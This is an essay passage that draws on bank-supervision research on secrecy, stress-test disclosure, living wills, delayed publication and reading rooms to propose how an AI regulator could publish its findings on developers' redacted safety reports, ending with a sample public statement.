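The main economic argument for secrecy is that banks will be less candid with their examiners if the examiners publish what they are told. A bank that reports a problem already has to deal with the examiner, and publication would mean dealing with the market too. Edward Prescott, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, set out this argument in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008), and *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) explains it without the mathematics.

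Publishing what examiners learn can change a bank's decision about whether to report a fault. In an invented example, the fault costs $2 million to fix. If the bank hides it, examiners have a 20% chance of finding it and imposing a $15 million fine, so hiding it costs $3 million on average and the bank does better to report it. But if the examiners publish what they learn, and customers then withdraw business worth $4 million, reporting the fault costs $6 million and the bank does better to hide it.

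The economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt reply in *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that the government should publish useful findings and raise the penalty for dishonesty. In the example, confession would again be cheaper than concealment if the fine were above $30 million or the chance of discovery were above 40%. An AI regulator might reach that chance of discovery with access to raw logs. Neither remedy helps with faults that a company has avoided looking for, and heavier fines for concealment may encourage it not to look.

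Secrecy also has drawbacks. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, a 2015 Philadelphia Fed working paper, models a regulator that has to be lenient to get honest answers in private. In this setting, publication is better when the regulator's own model of the bank is inaccurate. The result may apply to AI, where tests often measure danger poorly, but it partly depends on lenders charging banks more because they expect leniency.

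*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) gives the fullest account of the arguments for and against publication. When investors can see that a bank is taking large risks, they charge it more for funding, which gives its managers a reason to be careful. Publication also disciplines supervisors, because outsiders can question their tests. Goldstein and Sapra think the American stress tests of 2009 calmed investors largely because officials said beforehand what a bank needed in order to pass and what would happen if it failed. Europe's first tests, in 2010, had much less credibility. Ireland's two largest banks passed in July, and the country needed an international rescue in November. Because the results were public, everyone could see that the tests had been too easy.

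They also describe four costs, including the loss of mutual insurance between banks. Suppose two banks each need assets of 100 to avoid a crisis. Next month one will have 120 and the other 90, but nobody knows which. If they agree today to share, both will end up with 105. If a regulator first announces which bank is weak, the strong one will no longer agree. The table lists the four costs, with Prescott's argument about candour as a fifth.

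| Cost of publication | How it arises in banking | Does it apply to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Depositors withdraw money because they expect others to | No close equivalent; customers can leave without forcing others to follow |
| Lost insurance | Strong banks refuse to share risks with weak ones | No close equivalent |
| Gaming the test | Managers choose loans that pass over loans that are better in the long run | Yes; developers may train models to pass |
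| Less outside research | Investors study banks less, so officials learn less from market prices | Perhaps; outside researchers may test models less |
| Less candour | Telling an examiner also means telling the market | Yes |

Goldstein and Sapra mostly set aside the loss of trade secrets, because rivals gain what the disclosing company loses. For AI, this reasoning understates the harm of disclosure if the secret would help a careless rival build a dangerous model sooner or help a criminal defeat a safeguard.

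### Publishing part of the information

Goldstein and Sapra favour publishing results for the banking system as a whole over results for each bank. Pooled figures let an outsider check whether an industry is improving, but they work badly when the industry has few companies. If a regulator reports ten broken safeguards across five developers, one developer may have all ten. A developer that knows it had three can also work out that its rivals had seven between them. The annual summaries under the state AI laws will have the same problem.

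Large US banks publish part of their resolution plans, or living wills, which explain how each bank could close without a public rescue. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC receive the full plan, while the public receives a section on the bank's main businesses, finances and general strategy. In April 2016 the two agencies jointly declared five large banks' plans not credible and published letters explaining the main faults. Anyone could then compare a bank's reassuring summary with the agencies' criticism, and see a year or two later whether the agencies were satisfied. Outsiders still couldn't test detailed assumptions, such as how much cash a particular subsidiary would need.

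Delaying publication is another way to reduce harm. The Federal Reserve's discount window lends to banks that need cash, and the Fed names the borrowers about two years after each loan. By then the news is unlikely to start a run, but historians and critics can still check whom the central bank helped. The US consumer finance agency publishes a complaint once the company has responded or after 15 days, whichever comes first, so the company has time to give its side, according to *Disciplining Banks through Disclosure* (Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2025). With a two-year delay, AI safety information would still let people judge the officials but might come too late to affect anyone's choice of model.

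Inspector-general reviews show what supervisors did before a bank failed. An inspector general works within an agency but audits it independently of its managers. When a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the law requires the supervising agency's inspector general to explain why the bank failed and how well officials supervised it, normally within six months. The public can then check whether officials noticed the problem, when they acted, and whether they followed their own rules. Prescott and Slivinski also see a need to audit the supervisor after a failure, since officials may not describe their own work accurately.

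These reviews come too late for the bank's customers, and they miss leniency that happened to do no harm. The Silicon Valley Bank files would probably still be secret if the bank had survived. An AI law would need a different trigger for reviews, since there is no insurance fund whose losses could be measured. It could require a review whenever a model that officials had examined was involved in a serious incident. Each year, the inspector general should also review a few randomly chosen files from cases where nothing went wrong. Comparing these with the incident files would show whether a warning that officials missed was unusual or appears in almost every file.

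Reading rooms let people read the actual text but make it hard to collect in bulk. A 1990 law made US chemical plants estimate how far a toxic cloud could spread in their worst accident and how many people lived within its reach. The Environmental Protection Agency planned to put these scenarios online, but security officials feared that terrorists would use them to choose targets. Congress restricted access in 1999, and the government opened at least 50 reading rooms under rules issued in 2000. Visitors show identification and may take notes, but they can't photocopy anything. They can read about plants near where they live or work, and about up to ten others anywhere in the country each month.

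In a reading room, a parent can find out whether a plant's worst accident would reach her child's school, and then ask whether the school has an evacuation plan. A researcher would need about a hundred years to compare all of the roughly 12,000 plants in the programme. Reading rooms would suit AI test methods and results, which independent engineers could criticise, but not a simple trick for disabling a monitor, because a visitor could remember it.

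### Publishing ratings

Mehran and Spatt favor publishing parts of banks' confidential ratings. Supervisors told them that examiners may delay a downgrade for several quarters because they fear being wrong. If the public could see the ratings, investors would notice a late downgrade and the supervisory agency would have to explain it. A healthier bank might also buy a weak one earlier, while the weak bank still had some value.

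They call the fear of runs "likely a myth" and cite two leaks that did not cause runs. One revealed that 11 of 22 large banks had received a rating of 3 for operational risk and governance. But depositors couldn't tell from this count which banks to leave, so the leak is weak evidence about what would happen if regulators published each bank's grade. The deposit withdrawals after 1989 are a better reason for caution.

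Mehran and Spatt suggest in *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that outsiders might have raised the alarm about Silicon Valley Bank if they had known more about its condition. They concede, however, that publishing the supervisors' assessments most likely wouldn't have saved the bank, because the assessments were inadequate. A generous public rating might even have reassured depositors. Such a rating could also give false reassurance about AI, so a regulator would do better to publish what it checked than a grade.

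### A model public statement

Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the FDIC, suggested that large banks publish examiners' important findings alongside the banks' own explanations, ABA Banking Journal reported. An AI regulator could publish the findings itself and attach the developer's reply. It should issue a statement on every redacted safety document, including those it hasn't read. Goldstein and Sapra advise officials who publish bad news to announce a credible remedy with it, so the statement should include deadlines that outsiders can check.

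The list of things the regulator didn't check should be specific to the document, or it would soon become boilerplate, as the bank orders did. The following statement is about the imaginary developer whose report left out six test attacks. It doesn't reveal the redacted numbers or how any attack worked.

> The office has read the full text of the developer's safety report of 3 March. The file's digital fingerprint matches the one in the public version. Of the 12 redactions in the public version, ten protect details that would help an attacker or a competitor. The other two have no adequate justification, and the developer will publish those passages by 1 June. The redacted test results do not support the developer's description of its safeguards as "highly reliable", because the developer ran too few tests. It will correct the claim by 1 June. The office compared the results with the original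 logs, interviewed four employees separately, and ran ten new attacks. The logs include several attacks that the report omits. The developer says its software crashed during these attacks, but the office has not confirmed this. The office has ordered the developer to repeat them by 15 June and will publish its conclusion by 30 June. The model remains available in the meantime. One reviewer disagreed with that decision, and the inspector general has the reviewer's reasons. The office did not check whether the attacks resemble those of a skilled criminal, whether every customer's traffic passes through the safeguards, or whether the report's section on biological weapons is accurate. This statement does not certify that the model is safe. Nobody who worked on this review has worked for the developer in the past two years. The developer saw a draft and corrected one date, but had no power to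 change the findings. Its reply follows.
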